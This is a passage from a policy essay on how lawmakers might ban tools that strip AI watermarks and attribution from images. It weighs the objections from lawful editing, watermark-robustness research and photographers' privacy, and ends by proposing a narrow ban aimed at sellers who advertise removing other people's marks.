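The American and European bans on tools for breaking technical locks show how a legislature might write a ban on tools that remove watermarks or attribution. Their tests cover a product's design, other uses and marketing, while the clause that California dropped tested only its primary purpose.

The most common objection to banning removal tools is that people also use them for lawful editing. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is happy to disclose the use of AI but does not want a large mark across the picture. Other people need to remove labels that are wrong. Chinese platforms have flagged so much human work as AI that artists now draw on live video to prove the work is theirs. A ban that covered only tools whose primary purpose is removal would protect general-purpose editing software, but it would also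 achieve less. OCPL reports that some AI companies offer watermark-removal features that can remove the companies' own labels. If the best tools are ordinary features of large editors, a ban on specialist products would mostly move customers from small sellers to large ones.

The objection from research is harder to answer with a test of purpose. Researchers test whether a hidden mark is durable by trying to destroy it, and they must share their program for others to check the results. That program's primary purpose is plainly removal. California requires disclosures that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, and nobody can tell whether a provider has complied without trying to remove them. A ban would need an exception for this work, and section 1201 already has exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Publication is the difficult part, because a seller of removal services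 may use the same code as a university laboratory.

Privacy conflicts directly with photographers' interests. Provenance data may show when somebody took a picture and with which device, and a reporter protecting a source has good reason to delete it. California's distinction between system data and personal data meets much of this concern, because a ban on removal could be limited to the statement that AI made a picture. But the unique identifier in a hidden disclosure does not fit neatly into either category. It helps the wedding photographer because the provider may be able to connect it with a customer, and a dissident who edits a protest photograph would fear the same connection.

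The easiest ban to defend would cover only sellers who advertise the removal of other people's marks, with an exception for research and no protection for personal data. It would not apply to general editors or most free software. It would have to include copyright information expressly, because China's rule and the clause California dropped protect labels about AI, not a photographer's name on her picture.
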